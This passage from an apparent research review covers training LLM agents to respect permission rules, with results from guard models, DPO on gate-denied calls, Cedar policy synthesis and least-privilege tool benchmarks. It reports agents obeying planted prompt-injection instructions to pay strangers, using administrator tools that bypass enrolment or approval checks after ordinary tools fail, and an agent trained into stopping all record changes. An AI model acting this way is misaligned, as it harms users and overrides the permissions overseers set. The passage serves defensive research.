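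These calls were used to train a guard, a separate language model that reads the policy and judges each proposed call before it runs. The guard was Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters. After ten rounds of training, it let violating calls through in 8.2% of test episodes designed to produce one, down from 19.6% with the same prompt before training. On scenarios from groups that were not in the training data, the rate fell from 17.1% to 7.9%. The guard also blocked at least one call in 7.5% of episodes with harmless requests, up from 3.6%.

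Such a guard can apply a written policy that nobody has turned into code. Shang and colleagues recommend using executable checks directly where complete ones exist, which makes sense because the guard still makes errors. They did not train their acting agent, Claude Sonnet 5. The environments supply violating and compliant calls under the same rules, so a developer could build preference pairs from them, though Shang and colleagues did not.

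### How Policy-Verified Self-Training works

Yu's method needs only a gate and a set of tasks with an automatic test of success. It doesn't use demonstrations from a stronger model or human preference labels. The gate came from the NOMOS compiler, which Yu and colleagues built. Yu used the banking, travel and workspace tasks in AgentDojo and kept 23 of the user tasks, about 30%, for testing.

Qwen3-8B attempted each training task four times with each planted instruction, and also attempted the tasks without attacks. The gate was off, so forbidden calls ran and the trajectories continued. This produced the 2,351 trajectories that Yu scored.

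**Scoring.** Yu then replayed each trajectory through the gate, which tested every call against the facts available at that point. A trajectory gets a value u, which is 1 if the agent completed the task and 0 otherwise, and a value v, the number of calls the gate would have denied. They combine into a reward:

r = u − λv

Here λ is the penalty for each violation. Yu proposes this formula for future reinforcement learning but does not optimise it. His training uses only whether the task succeeded and whether v is zero.

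In the supervised stage, Yu used successful trajectories with no violations as demonstrations for SFT. The model was trained with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. This stage alone reduced the share of violating trajectories on the test tasks from 37.2% to 28.8%.

For each task, Yu paired a successful trajectory that had no violations with one that had at least one violation. This produced 113 pairs, 30 from banking, 57 from travel and 26 from workspace tasks. Tasks that the agent never completed without a violation produced no pairs. This happened with the banking task of paying a bill stored in a file, because the gate refuses that legitimate payment and so every successful attempt counts as a violation. DPO therefore neither directly penalised the correct payment on that task nor used it as a preferred example.

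Yu cut each rejected trajectory after the first turn that contained a denied call. In the banking example, the preferred trajectory loads the transactions, reads the file, pays Anna and reports to the user. The rejected one loads the transactions, reads the file, pays the stranger and ends there. If the agent also went on to pay Anna, the cut removes that payment, so training does not make paying Anna less likely.

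**Preference training.** The last stage is DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. For a task x with a preferred trajectory w and a rejected trajectory l, the loss in the form given by Mishra and colleagues is:

L = log(1 + e^(−βΔ))

Δ = log [π(w | x) ÷ π_ref(w | x)] − log [π(l | x) ÷ π_ref(l | x)]

The term π(w | x) is the probability that the model in training assigns to the preferred trajectory, and π_ref(w | x) is the probability that a reference model assigns to it. In Yu's experiment, the reference model is a frozen copy of the model from the end of the supervised stage. Δ therefore measures how far training has shifted probability from the rejected trajectory to the preferred one. The constant β, which Yu set to 0.1, controls how strongly the loss responds to that shift.

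At the start, the two models are identical, so Δ is 0 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. Suppose training makes the preferred trajectory 148 times more probable and the rejected one 148 times less probable. Since log 148 is about 5, Δ is about 10 and the loss falls to 0.31. In a trajectory of 500 tokens (the short pieces of text a model generates), raising each token's probability by only about 1% makes the whole trajectory 148 times more probable. The gradient shrinks as the two trajectories separate, so the pairs that the model separates least have the most influence.

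The loss depends only on the difference, so it also falls if both trajectories become less probable and the rejected one's probability drops faster. To counter this, Yu added a supervised term, with a weight of 0.3, that rewards the model for keeping the preferred trajectory probable.

The loss doesn't identify the rule that the call broke, so the model has to learn from 113 comparisons why a payment to Anna is acceptable and one to a stranger is not. The rule "avoid unknown recipients" fits these comparisons, but if the preferred trajectories contain few payments, "avoid `send_money`" fits almost as well.

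### Results and controls

Yu tested the trained models on the held-out tasks with planted instructions and with the gate off. The table compares the untrained model with four versions trained with DPO. All four started from the same supervised model and used the same preferred trajectories and training settings. They differed in how Yu chose and cut the rejected trajectories. The ± figures are standard deviations over three training runs.

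| Rejected trajectories used in DPO | Training runs | Trajectories with a violation | Successful attacks | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | – | 37.2% | 12.4% | 35.5% |
| Denied by the gate | 3 | 10.3% ± 0.9 | 0.5% | 39.9% |
| Any failed attempt | 3 | 20.2% ± 2.8 | 1.2% | 45.1% |
| Failed attempts with no violation | 3 | 31.9% ± 0.9 | 6.5% | 41.0% |
| Attempts in which the attack succeeded | 1 | 22.0% | 0.4% | 40.2% |

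The control with violation-free failures tests whether DPO reduces violations when given any contrast between good and bad attempts. Its violation rate rose slightly, from 28.8% after the supervised stage to 31.9%. The control had 73 pairs, compared with 113 in the gate-based set, and only 6 of them came from banking tasks. The number of pairs does not explain the gap, because violations were at 6.2% in a single run when Yu cut the gate-based set to 73 pairs. The different mix of tasks could still contribute.

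To test whether a developer needs the gate to choose rejected examples, one control used any failed attempt. A success test is enough to find these failures, and 29 of the 53 distinct failures in this set happened to contain a violation. The result, 20.2%, was about halfway between the results for the set with no violations and the set with only violations. The model trained on this control set also completed the most user tasks, 45.1%, so gate-based pairs gave better compliance but somewhat lower task completion than this control. Compared with the untrained model, training on gate-based pairs raised completion overall but lowered it on travel tasks.

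The attack-based set shows what a developer could achieve by training against prompt injection alone. Its successful attacks were identified from AgentDojo's record of whether the attacker's goal was met, which a developer would not normally have. Training on this set reduced successful attacks as much as training on the gate-based set did, but left more than twice as many trajectories with violations. One reason is that the gate also marks forbidden calls in attacks that fail. Only 34 of the 63 distinct trajectories in the attack-based set contained a call the gate would deny.

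The comparison of violations favours the gate-based model, because the same gate selected its training examples and measured the violations. The comparison of successful attacks favours the attack-based model in the same way, because the benchmark's attack record selected its examples and measured the outcome. The gate-based model still had a similar rate of successful attacks, 0.5% against 0.4%, so it is less likely to have learned only the quirks of its gate. Neither measure would detect an injected payment that went to a known payee and did not achieve the attacker's goal.

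The results are also less certain than about 240 test runs per model would suggest, because those runs come from only 23 user tasks, each repeated with different attacks. Yu accounted for this by resampling whole tasks to estimate confidence intervals. On the 230 combinations that every model could finish within its context limit, the violation rate with gate-based pairs was 26.6 percentage points lower than with violation-free failures (95% interval 11.0 to 44.9) and 12.5 points lower than with attack-based pairs (95% interval 0.4 to 28.9). The first difference is clear, but the second could be very small.

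The standard deviations in the table also understate the uncertainty because Yu used the same trajectories and pairs in all three runs, varying only the initial LoRA weights and the order of the data. New attempts would produce different pairs and probably a wider spread. Results from a second model, Qwen3-4B, are somewhat reassuring. After Yu trained it on its own attempts, its violations fell from 37.3% to 10.2%, while the version with violation-free failures remained at 28.6%. However, Qwen3-4B also completed fewer tasks after training.

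### Where to cut and how many pairs to use

A gate gives a reason to reject a trajectory and identifies where it went wrong. Yu tested how much the location matters by cutting the same rejected trajectories at a random turn instead. A random cut can fall before the forbidden call, which leaves only harmless steps in the rejected example. It can also fall long after the call, so that training makes correct steps less likely along with the violation.

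The violation rate was 9.2% with the cut at the denied call and 16.9% with a random cut. On the common set of 230 combinations, the difference was 6.9 points, with an interval from 0.0 to 17.3. Cutting at the denied call probably helps, but the evidence is weak because each figure comes from one training run. In a separate test of matched situations, the model trained with the cut at the denied call made 10 of 41 permitted calls, and the model trained with a random cut made 7. This difference is too small to show whether cutting at the denied call protects permitted behaviour.

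The choice of trajectories mattered more. Even with random cuts, gate-rejected trajectories led to 7.4 points fewer violations than arbitrary failures did (interval 1.3 to 15.0). This comparison is fairer than the one in the main table because both sets were cut the same way. Yu also tried cutting the attack-based trajectories at their first call that changed something, which made no clear difference (estimated change 1.8 points, interval −3.0 to 8.0). The first such call may not be the forbidden one, so the cut could penalise a change the user had requested.

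Most of the reduction in violations came from the first few dozen pairs. The supervised model had a violation rate of 29.5% in the run that Yu used for this test. After DPO, the rate was 17.3% with 28 pairs, 11.8% with 56, 6.2% with 73 and 9.2% with 113. The rise between 73 and 113 pairs does not show that more data was harmful, since each figure comes from one run and the three runs with 113 pairs ranged from 9.2% to 11.0%.

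### When rejected calls do not help

Kovalenko and Redchych found no such benefit. They built a simulated office assistant with 18 tools, each with a declaration of whether it only computes something, reads data, makes a change that can later be corrected, or does something irreversible, such as sending an email. A program can use these declarations to check whether the agent obtained confirmation before an irreversible call, read the current data before changing it, and avoided repeating a change when that would create a duplicate.

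Their training pairs isolate mistakes more precisely than Yu's because each pair contains a correct action and a rejected action after the same history, while the two trajectories in one of Yu's pairs may differ from the first step. Besides DPO, they tried two methods that act directly on the rejected action. Unlikelihood training lowers the probability of its tokens. Negative preference optimisation does the same but uses a reference model to limit how far the probability falls. All three methods started from the same supervised model, and on the held-out tests none ever performed better than a control that had only supervised training. An initial round failed because of three errors in scaling the losses, which the researchers corrected before reaching this conclusion.

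The result may differ from Yu's because the rejected calls came from a different source. Yu used mistakes his model had made, while Kovalenko and Redchych constructed theirs from reference trajectories. If the supervised model was already unlikely to make the constructed mistakes, lowering their probability further would change little. Yu's control fits this explanation, since DPO on failures without violations also gave no improvement over the supervised stage.

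Another possible explanation is that supervised training left fewer mistakes to correct. It raised task success in the simulated office from 53% to 99% on familiar kinds of task, whereas Yu's supervised model still broke a rule in more than a quarter of trajectories under attack. But success was only 81% on unfamiliar office tasks and 83% in an online shop the model had never seen, which left room for improvement. No experiment has compared natural and constructed mistakes on the same agent and tasks, so the cause remains uncertain. For now, the positive result applies to small Qwen models under prompt injection, trained on their own violations.

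### How much of the checker's output helps

Yu's pairs use the fact that the gate denied a call and the position of that call, but discard the rest of the gate's report, which includes the rule, the predicate and the change that would have made the call acceptable. Yu leaves open how training could use the discarded information. *RAISE* (Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers, 2026) is the closest systematic test, comparing six ways to train on a verifier's feedback. Its models write access rules for other software to enforce but do not act under those rules themselves, so the experiment does not measure obedience.

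The models translate written requirements into Cedar, a language for access-control policies. One requirement in the dataset lets finance managers make payments only during business hours. The invoice must also be approved, unless the manager is on the corporate network. A model might write the network exception as a separate permission. The policy then looks reasonable, but it lets managers on the corporate network pay outside business hours. A solver can expose this error with a counterexample, such as a payment request from the corporate network at midnight.

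The solver in *AUTOCEDAR* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) tests each policy against a plan containing ceilings, which limit the requests a policy may allow, and floors, which are requests it must allow. In a music-sharing app, for example, a ceiling might limit downloads to the band and the producer, and a floor might require that band members can download tracks that are not under embargo. The floors matter because a policy that denied everything would satisfy every ceiling. Yu's gate has no equivalent of a floor, so an agent that never calls a guarded tool has a perfect record with it. Only the separate test of task success favours using the tool.

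AutoCedar uses counterexamples without training the model. A language model proposes a policy, the verifier returns the failures with instructions to tighten or loosen the policy, and the model tries again. This is an old program-synthesis method, with a language model as the synthesiser. AutoCedar eventually satisfied the plan in all 221 benchmark tasks, but it needs the verifier, the plan and often several model calls for each new policy. Zhou and colleagues wanted a model that could write a correct policy in one attempt.

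They first fine-tuned two Qwen models on 4,386 verified policies. On 375 test scenarios, the share of correct policies rose from 2.7% to 42.9% for the 9-billion-parameter model and from 28.8% to 46.4% for the 27-billion-parameter model. They then applied each of six reinforcement-learning methods to the fine-tuned models. The table shows how much each method changed the share of correct policies, in percentage points.

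| Method | Feedback used in training | 9B model | 27B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary Reward GRPO | Whether the policy passes the whole plan | +0.54 | −1.60 |
| Coverage Reward GRPO | The share of checks it passes | −0.80 | +0.53 |
| Formal Dominance GRPO | Which checks it passes | +0.80 | −2.93 |
| Critique-GRPO | Descriptions of failed checks, used to revise the policy | −0.26 | −0.27 |
| SDPO | Descriptions of failed checks, used by the model to teach itself | +0.80 | −0.80 |
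| RAISE-OC | Descriptions and counterexamples, used as hints for new attempts | +4.00 | +1.60 |

GRPO compares attempts at the same task. With pass-or-fail feedback, if every attempt fails, they all receive the same score and the model learns nothing from that task. This happened in 39% of groups of attempts for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. Partial credit for passing some checks did not solve the problem, since a policy can pass more checks and still be wrong.

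RAISE-OC samples eight policies and, if all are wrong, selects up to four of the checks they failed most often. It then samples eight new policies, each with a hint about one of those checks and, where available, a counterexample. The verifier tests every new policy against the complete plan, so a policy that fixes one problem but creates another earns no reward.

The hints will not be available when the model is in use, so the training has to improve its answers without them. RAISE-OC weights each token by this ratio:

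ρ = probability of the token without the hint ÷ probability of the token with the hint

A token that the model would almost never have generated without the hint gets a low weight. A successful policy therefore influences training mainly to the extent that the model could have written it unaided. Without this weighting, the gains were 1.34 and 0.80 points instead of 4.00 and 1.60.

The differences between most of the methods are too small to rank them. A difference of 0.80 points is three test scenarios, and Zhou and colleagues trained each version only once. RAISE-OC solved 15 more scenarios than the supervised model at nine billion parameters and 6 more at 27 billion. On the larger model, it beat the next-best method by only four scenarios. It also drew extra samples for the difficult tasks, which may account for part of its advantage. The results show that adding detail to the feedback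 is not enough, because two other methods used the same descriptions of failed checks with no clear benefit.

The same details were much more useful when the model could read them. Zhou and colleagues showed the supervised nine-billion-parameter model the checks it had failed, with the counterexamples, and asked for a corrected policy. Correct policies rose from 42.9% to 64.0%, while telling the model only that it had failed added two points. Sankar and colleagues found a smaller effect with agents that do have to obey rules. Their agents recovered from 48 blocked actions when the gate's message included the failed rule and a hint, compared with 34 when the gate only blocked the call. Neither gain requires changing the model's weights, but both last only as long as the model receives the feedback.

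A version of RAISE-OC for agents would use the gate's report as a temporary hint. After a rejected payment, the developer could sample new attempts with a reminder that the recipient must be someone the user named or has paid before, then train the model to reproduce the successful attempts without the reminder. This may work less well than it does for Cedar, where a solver can check a policy against every possible request, because an agent's gate can check only the calls in the sampled attempts. The hint would also be wrong wherever the compiled rule is wrong.

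## Training on demonstrations of permitted behaviour

Demonstrations give a model behaviour to copy, unlike rejected calls, which show it what to avoid. Yu's method began with demonstrations, and several other methods use nothing else. Demonstrations are good at teaching a model to carry out a procedure, but they teach the limits of a permission much less reliably.

### The training objective

SFT makes the tokens of a demonstration more probable. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents*, write the loss for a tool-using agent as:

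L = −Σ log p(y_t | y_<t)

Here y_t is the token at position t and y_<t is everything before it. The sum covers only the tokens the model generates, in its reasoning and its tool calls. A token the model gives a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one at 0.99 adds 0.01, so training acts mostly on tokens to which the model gives lower probability. In a transfer to Anna, the tool name and punctuation may already be nearly certain, and most of the loss then comes from the tokens that specify the recipient.

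The user's messages and the tool results stay in the context but do not count towards the loss. If they did, a trajectory with a planted instruction would also train the model to write such instructions. Yu restricts the loss in the same way.

The formula does not refer to any permission rule. A trajectory in which the agent pays the stranger would work equally well as a training target, so compliance depends entirely on which trajectories the developer chooses.

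### Sources of demonstrations

Liu and colleagues took correct tool calls from a program that generates benchmark tasks and had people curate the accompanying reasoning. Scripted calls are easy to produce wherever a program can compute the right answer, and some developers use them to prepare a model for reinforcement learning. LeanGuard's search for a permitted version of a blocked call could supply more of these calls.

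A stronger model can also provide the demonstrations. In *Training the Orchestrator*, Mangannavar, Dugar and colleagues (2026) recorded GPT-5-mini as it repaired formal descriptions of planning problems, choosing one of 21 repair routines at each step. They kept only trajectories that ended in a plan that a separate validation program accepted. After augmentation and a second filter, they had 12,000 to 15,000 decisions for training a small model. With three fixed rules handling the easy choices, the small model matched or exceeded GPT-5-mini's success rate, and choosing the routines cost about 1/45 as much.

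The validator used by Mangannavar and colleagues examines only the final plan, so it can accept a trajectory that recovers from a poor choice. Their assumption that every decision in an accepted trajectory is correct is therefore too strong. This problem is serious for permission rules, because paying the right person does not undo an earlier payment to a stranger, so the filter has to examine every call.

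Finally, developers can use the agent's own successful runs as demonstrations, with or without a checker to remove those that broke a rule. This needs no teacher, and the demonstrations show only what the model can already do. But it provides no demonstrations of permitted behaviour for tasks that the model never completes within the rules.

### Where permission ends

Suppose one demonstration shows the assistant paying Anna 40 euros and another shows it paying the landlord 600. Both are consistent with a rule that allows payments to anyone in the account's history, a rule that allows payments under 1,000 euros, or no rule at all. More payments of the same kind would not distinguish between these possibilities. A demonstration in which the assistant reads the planted request and ignores it is more informative, but it lowers the probability of the forbidden payment only indirectly, by making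 another action more likely at that point.

Yu's test of matched situations shows that a model may learn little about the boundary between permitted and forbidden calls. In each of 41 contexts, the agent could call the same tool with a permitted or a forbidden target, or make neither call. The untrained Qwen3-8B made 23 forbidden calls and 8 permitted ones. After SFT on successes that the checker had approved, it made 17 forbidden calls and 4 permitted ones. The smaller Qwen3-4B did better, as its forbidden calls fell from 8 to 6 and its permitted calls rose from 6 to 12. These counts are small and come from single training runs.

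### Errors that compound

Demonstrations also cover only the situations that competent behaviour leads to. An agent that opens the wrong file is in a context that no demonstration contains, where a second mistake is more likely. Suppose the agent has a 1% chance of leaving the demonstrated path at each step and never returns. On average, it spends about half a step off the path in a 10-step run and about two steps in a 20-step run. Doubling the length of the run roughly quadruples the number of steps off the path, because the agent has twice as many chances to leave and about twice as many steps remaining once it has left.

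The classical remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, which Ross and colleagues introduced in 2011. *Memento No More* (2025), which trains agents on corrective hints, describes the procedure as a loop:

1. Train the agent on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Run the agent and record the situations it reaches, including those that follow its mistakes.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of these situations.
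4. Add the answers to the training data, retrain, and repeat from step 2.

For language-model agents, the expert is usually a stronger model. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025), the student model begins a trajectory and the expert takes over partway, showing how to continue from the point the student reached. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) interleaves the expert's turns with the student's in the same rollout. On software-engineering tasks, this method outperformed SFT, GRPO and a related distillation method for models with four and eight billion parameters. Those experiments measured whether agents completed programming tasks, not whether they obeyed permission rules.

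For permission rules, the expert would have to know the rule and find a permitted way to continue. A checker can judge any call the agent makes in an unfamiliar situation, but most checkers do not propose an alternative. The expert would also have to intervene early, since an expert who takes over after the transfer to the stranger can only report it.

### Filtering an agent's own successes

Yu tested how much a checker adds when a developer trains an agent on its own successes. One version of Qwen3-8B learned from 181 successful trajectories, regardless of the calls they contained. Another learned from 158 successful trajectories in which the checker would have denied no calls. Each set had at most eight trajectories per task.

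On held-out AgentDojo tasks, training on all successful trajectories reduced the share of trajectories with violations from 37.2% to 30.8%. Training only on the successful trajectories that passed the checker reduced it to 28.8%. The 28.8% is an average over three training runs with a standard deviation of 2.0 points, and the 30.8% comes from a single run, so the difference could easily be chance. Successful attacks fell from 12.4% to about 5.5% with both methods.

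The checker made so little difference because only about one in eight successful training trajectories contained a call the gate would deny. Some of those calls were changes the user had requested, so the checker also removed some good demonstrations. Most of the evidence about forbidden calls was in the failed trajectories, which SFT discards with or without a checker. A compliance checker should matter more where agents often succeed by breaking rules.

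SFT had the advantage of doing little harm to task completion. With Qwen3-4B, filtered SFT reduced the share of trajectories with violations from 37.3% to 31.4% and raised completion from 48.6% to 52.5%. The DPO stage cut this model's violations much further but lowered completion to 38.0%.

### Demonstrations for an airline agent

Yu also trained Qwen3-8B on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves a simulated customer under a written policy. Gemma 4, a model with 26 billion parameters, generated the first demonstrations while running behind a gate. Yu kept 119 trajectories that completed the task and broke none of 16 handwritten rules.

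The table covers 60 test conversations run without a gate, three on each of 20 tasks. The counts of record-changing calls are calculated from the rates that Yu reports.

| Training | Tasks completed | Record-changing calls | Calls that broke a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.7% | 192 | 170 (88.5%) |
| SFT on airline demonstrations | 23.3% | 44 | 18 (40.9%) |
| SFT on airline and retail demonstrations | 35.0% | 45 | 15 (33.3%) |
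| SFT on airline demonstrations and the trained agent's own successes | 40.0% | 47 | 22 (46.8%) |
| The previous version, then DPO on calls the checker rejected | 31.7% | 0 | – |
| The same version, then DPO on failures chosen without the checker | 30.0% | 24 | 10 (41.7%) |

The first set of demonstrations cut forbidden changes from 170 to 18, while permitted changes rose from 22 to 26. Task completion barely changed until Yu added retail demonstrations, but that version also increased the airline demonstrations from 119 to 338, so the retail data may not be the reason.

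The training data for the three SFT versions included trajectories from 10, 12 and 11 of the 20 test tasks respectively, and both DPO versions started from the third SFT version, so only the untrained model was tested on entirely new tasks. The same handwritten rules were used to select the demonstrations and measure the violations, and each version had one training run. The fall from 88.5% to 40.9% therefore shows that the model can reproduce compliant behaviour on partly familiar tasks, but not that it would do so on new ones.

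DPO on rejected calls made the agent stop changing records. τ²-bench measures success by comparing the final database with the expected one, so a forbidden change usually fails the task as well. Without a gate, only 10 of the 189 successes on the training tasks contained a violation. The rejected trajectories contained many changes of the kinds the tasks required, so training made those less likely too. Some tasks require no change to the database, so the resulting agent still completed 31.7% of its tasks, more than the untrained model, and would have looked like an improvement on completion and violation rates alone.

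### Choosing a more powerful tool than the task needs

Yang and colleagues trained agents in two stages, with demonstrations first and GRPO second. Their target was over-privileged tool selection, which means using a powerful tool while a narrower one could still do the job. Privilege here covers the authority a tool has, how much it affects, how long its effects last and how much data it exposes. For a task x, let U_i(x) be the set of tools that can complete the task and that the agent has not yet ruled out at step i. If p(t) is the privilege level of tool t, choosing tool h at that step is over-privileged when:

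there is a tool l in U_i(x) with p(l) < p(h)

The ToolPrivBench benchmark makes all its tools available to the agent, so choosing a powerful one violates the general principle of least privilege rather than a specific prohibition. Each of the 544 scenarios has three narrow and three powerful tools. Two language models had to agree that each tool could complete the task alone, and human reviewers then audited the scenarios.

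Each narrow tool returns a temporary error on the first call and succeeds on the second. The powerful tools work immediately. In one scenario, the user asked to enrol a student in a biology course, and the ordinary enrolment tool was briefly unreachable. Qwen3-4B switched to an administrator's tool that bypasses the enrolment checks, although it had not yet tried two other ordinary tools.

Yang and colleagues tested eleven models, giving each up to five turns per scenario. The table shows how often each model made an over-privileged choice. The overall rates are calculated from the published rates for five types of risk and the number of scenarios of each type. The table includes three of those types: using administrator-level access, bypassing a validation or approval step, and affecting more users or systems than the task requires.

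| Model | All scenarios | Administrator access | Bypassed checks | Wider effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 64.9% | 83.5% | 87.1% | 37.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 72.7% | 74.1% | 28.3% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 43.4% | 51.8% | 41.4% | 24.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 37.1% | 49.6% | 49.1% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.3% | 42.4% | 45.7% | 13.1% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 31.8% | 37.4% | 29.3% | 22.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21.7% | 27.3% | 19.0% | 18.2% |
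| Gemini 3 Flash | 17.5% | 27.3% | 21.6% | 6.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.7% | 14.4% | 5.2% | 2.0% |
| GLM-5 | 8.6% | 12.9% | 3.4% | 1.0% |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 2.6% | 3.6% | 0.9% | 1.0% |

Most of GPT-5.2's over-privileged choices came after a narrow tool had failed. Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern in DeepSeek-v3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast, Kimi K2.5 and the Qwen models.

Training models to refuse harmful requests did not stop them from choosing over-privileged tools. After Qwen2.5-7B was trained with AgentAlign, an existing method for teaching such refusals, its score for harmful behaviour on a separate benchmark fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Ministral 8B's rate of over-privileged choices fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%. An instruction to prefer narrow tools and retry them reduced over-privileged choices more, but its effect weakened after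 failures.

### Two-stage training for narrow tools

For the first stage, Yang and colleagues had a Qwen3.5-397B model generate 1,994 demonstrations on separate scenarios. Each contains written reasoning about how the tools' permissions compare and whether an error is temporary or shows a real limitation. The demonstrations include failed calls, so the student model also learns how to respond to them. The demonstrations had to be constructed as examples of ideal conduct because Qwen3.5-397B itself made an over-privileged choice in a third of the benchmark's scenarios.

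The second stage used GRPO on 1,199 new prompts, with eight rollouts for each. The reward has two parts:

R = R_base + clip(Δ, −0.6, 0.1)

Δ adjusts for response length and efficiency, and the clip function keeps it between −0.6 and 0.1. R_base depends on the order in which the agent used the tools:

| What the agent did | R_base |
|---|---|
| Completed the task with narrow tools only | 1 |
| Tried every narrow tool before any powerful one, but did not complete the task with narrow tools only | 0.3 |
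| Used a powerful tool before trying every narrow one | −1 |
| Anything else, such as giving up early | 0.1 |

If four rollouts of the same task received these four rewards, with no adjustment for length, their average reward would be 0.1. GRPO would make the first two rollouts more likely and the third less likely, even if the third had completed the task.

After both stages, Qwen3-8B made over-privileged choices in 27.0% of scenarios, down from 64.9%. The final rate was 39.7% for Qwen3-4B and 18.9% for a version of it that reasons at length before acting. Scores on general knowledge and mathematics fell by at most two points. In one scenario, the user asked to correct an article's timestamp while a publishing tool was down for maintenance. The untrained Qwen3-4B used an administrator's override, while the trained one submitted an ordinary correction request and repeated it after a timeout.

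The published tests do not show how much each stage contributed. The main comparison covers the untrained model, the model with the instruction in its prompt and the fully trained model, but not a model trained with SFT alone. Yang and colleagues did try GRPO without SFT on the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B, and its reward collapsed to almost zero. They suggest that the model could not yet produce enough valid tool calls to find a rewarded trajectory. The demonstrations were therefore necessary in this set-up, but they might have mainly taught the model how to call tools, leaving GRPO to teach the preference for narrow tools.

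Another weakness is that training and testing used the same pattern of failures, in which a second attempt always works. No scenario required a powerful tool, so an agent that had learned only to keep retrying narrow tools would do very well. The benchmark did not test whether an agent would switch to a powerful tool when it needed one.

### Training a policy document into the model

Demonstrations can also replace the policy in the prompt. Liu and colleagues report that policy documents in real applications can reach about 50,000 tokens, which the model must process again for every request. They trained Qwen models on demonstrations in which a short identifier replaced the document, so the model had to supply the content from its weights. Researchers call this policy internalisation.

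The generated tasks require the agent to work out tool arguments from conditional rules. A rule of depth one has a single if-else condition, and a rule of depth three has nested conditions. The table gives the share of tasks each model completed, first with the policy in the prompt and no training, then with the policy removed.

| Model and rule depth | Policy in prompt | 1,000 demonstrations | 30,000 demonstrations | 30,000, with extra policy training |
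|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, depth one | 82% | 3% | 78% | 80% |
| Qwen3-32B, depth three | 53% | 1% | 36% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, depth one | 7% | 4% | 98% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, depth three | 1% | 0% | 52% | 85% |

SFT alone needed thousands of demonstrations and performed poorly on nested conditions. The extra training in the last column comes before SFT and computes the loss over all tokens rather than only the model's reasoning and calls. A language model sorts the policy's statements by kind and writes training material for each: paraphrases and questions with answers for facts, examples of good responses for rules of conduct, and simulated cases to work through for conditional rules. With 1,000 demonstrations, adding this training raised Qwen3-32B's result at depth three from 1% to 16%.

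On τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, Liu and colleagues had only 282 demonstrations, all successful attempts by Qwen3-32B itself. The model completed 27.0% of tasks with the policy in the prompt, 23.5% after SFT without the policy, and 28.7% with the extra training. Each figure comes from one run, so the small gain over prompting may be noise, but the method roughly preserved performance with a shorter prompt. The completion rates do not measure violations separately.

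Rules learned in training proved hard to change with new instructions. Liu and colleagues tested Qwen3-32B on tasks at depth three where new instructions overrode part of the policy. The untrained model completed 53% with the policy in its prompt. After supervised fine-tuning (SFT) it completed none, however many demonstrations it had seen, and the extra training raised this to at most 25%. When the new instructions replaced the whole policy, no trained version completed more than 8%. If a bank lowered its payment limit, for example, the agent could keep applying the old one.

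The trained models were also poor at answering questions about their policy. With the extra training, the score fell from 59 to 13 out of 100 as the number of demonstrations rose from 1,000 to 30,000. Liu and colleagues think that SFT tends to teach the model solutions to particular tasks instead of an understanding of the rules, and the failures with overrides support this view. For permissions that change often, keeping the policy in the prompt looks safer, however many tokens it uses.

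### Inferring the rule from examples

Sometimes a rule is unwritten, and people's behaviour is the only evidence of it. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning uses experts' demonstrations to infer the constraints they follow (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024, *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*). *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) chooses the constraints that make the demonstrations most likely.

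Suppose a robot can reach its goal equally well by a bridge or a road, and all ten demonstrations use the road. The chance of this would be 1 in 1,024 if both routes were allowed and equally likely, but it would be certain if the bridge were forbidden, so the method infers a ban on the bridge. However, banning any action that the demonstrations happen to omit never makes them less likely. Likelihood alone therefore favours the strictest rule that fits the demonstrations, so the method also needs a criterion for when to stop adding constraints.

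Security researchers have met the opposite error, where learned rules allow too much. This was a central concern with sparse data in 2014 work that learned access rules from system logs. *VEPA* (2026), which updates an agent's formal policy as new cases arrive, traces the idea back to that work. Examples of permitted behaviour alone don't determine where the boundary lies, so a learned rule can be too strict or too loose. Labelled violations can narrow down where it could lie.

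*Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (Chua, Wang and Yao, 2025) uses both good and bad demonstrations. The experiment has a grid of 25 rooms, one of which is dangerous, and an agent that can move in four directions. A cost function estimates the probability that a move breaks the constraint. Its training target is 0 for every move in a good demonstration and 1 for every move in a bad one. The agent then maximises the reward for reaching the goal minus half the estimated cost.

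The agent entered danger 0.83 times per episode on average, compared with 1.76 without a constraint and 1.10 with a handwritten one. It reached the goal safely in only about 20% of episodes, and the results varied widely between trials. A version built on DistilBERT, a small language model, had no violations but succeeded in only 20% of episodes, while the handwritten constraint gave 90% success with 0.08 violations. Part of the problem may be that every move in a bad demonstration is labelled a violation, including the harmless moves before the dangerous one. Yu avoided this by cutting rejected trajectories at the forbidden call. The constraint in the main experiment is a table of numbers rather than a sentence that anyone could read and correct, despite the paper's title.

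*AutoSpec* (2026) aims to produce readable rules using inductive logic programming, which searches for rules that cover the examples labelled unsafe and exclude those labelled safe. Its data include 191 recordings of agents running code, 91 of them unsafe, and 100 recordings of household robots. For the code recordings, a language model generated safe operations that resemble the unsafe ones but don't trigger the security predicates. This probably makes the two groups easier to separate than in real use, where a harmless command may well delete a file or open a network connection.

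## Rewarding and penalising rule-following in reinforcement learning

With SFT and DPO, the developer chooses the training examples before training starts. In reinforcement learning, the agent keeps making new attempts and a program scores each one. To discourage violations, the score has to reflect the permission rules as well as task success. The simplest way to do this is to subtract a penalty for each violation. But training can still reinforce violations if the penalty is too small, and can teach the agent to do nothing if it is too large.

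### Choosing the size of the penalty

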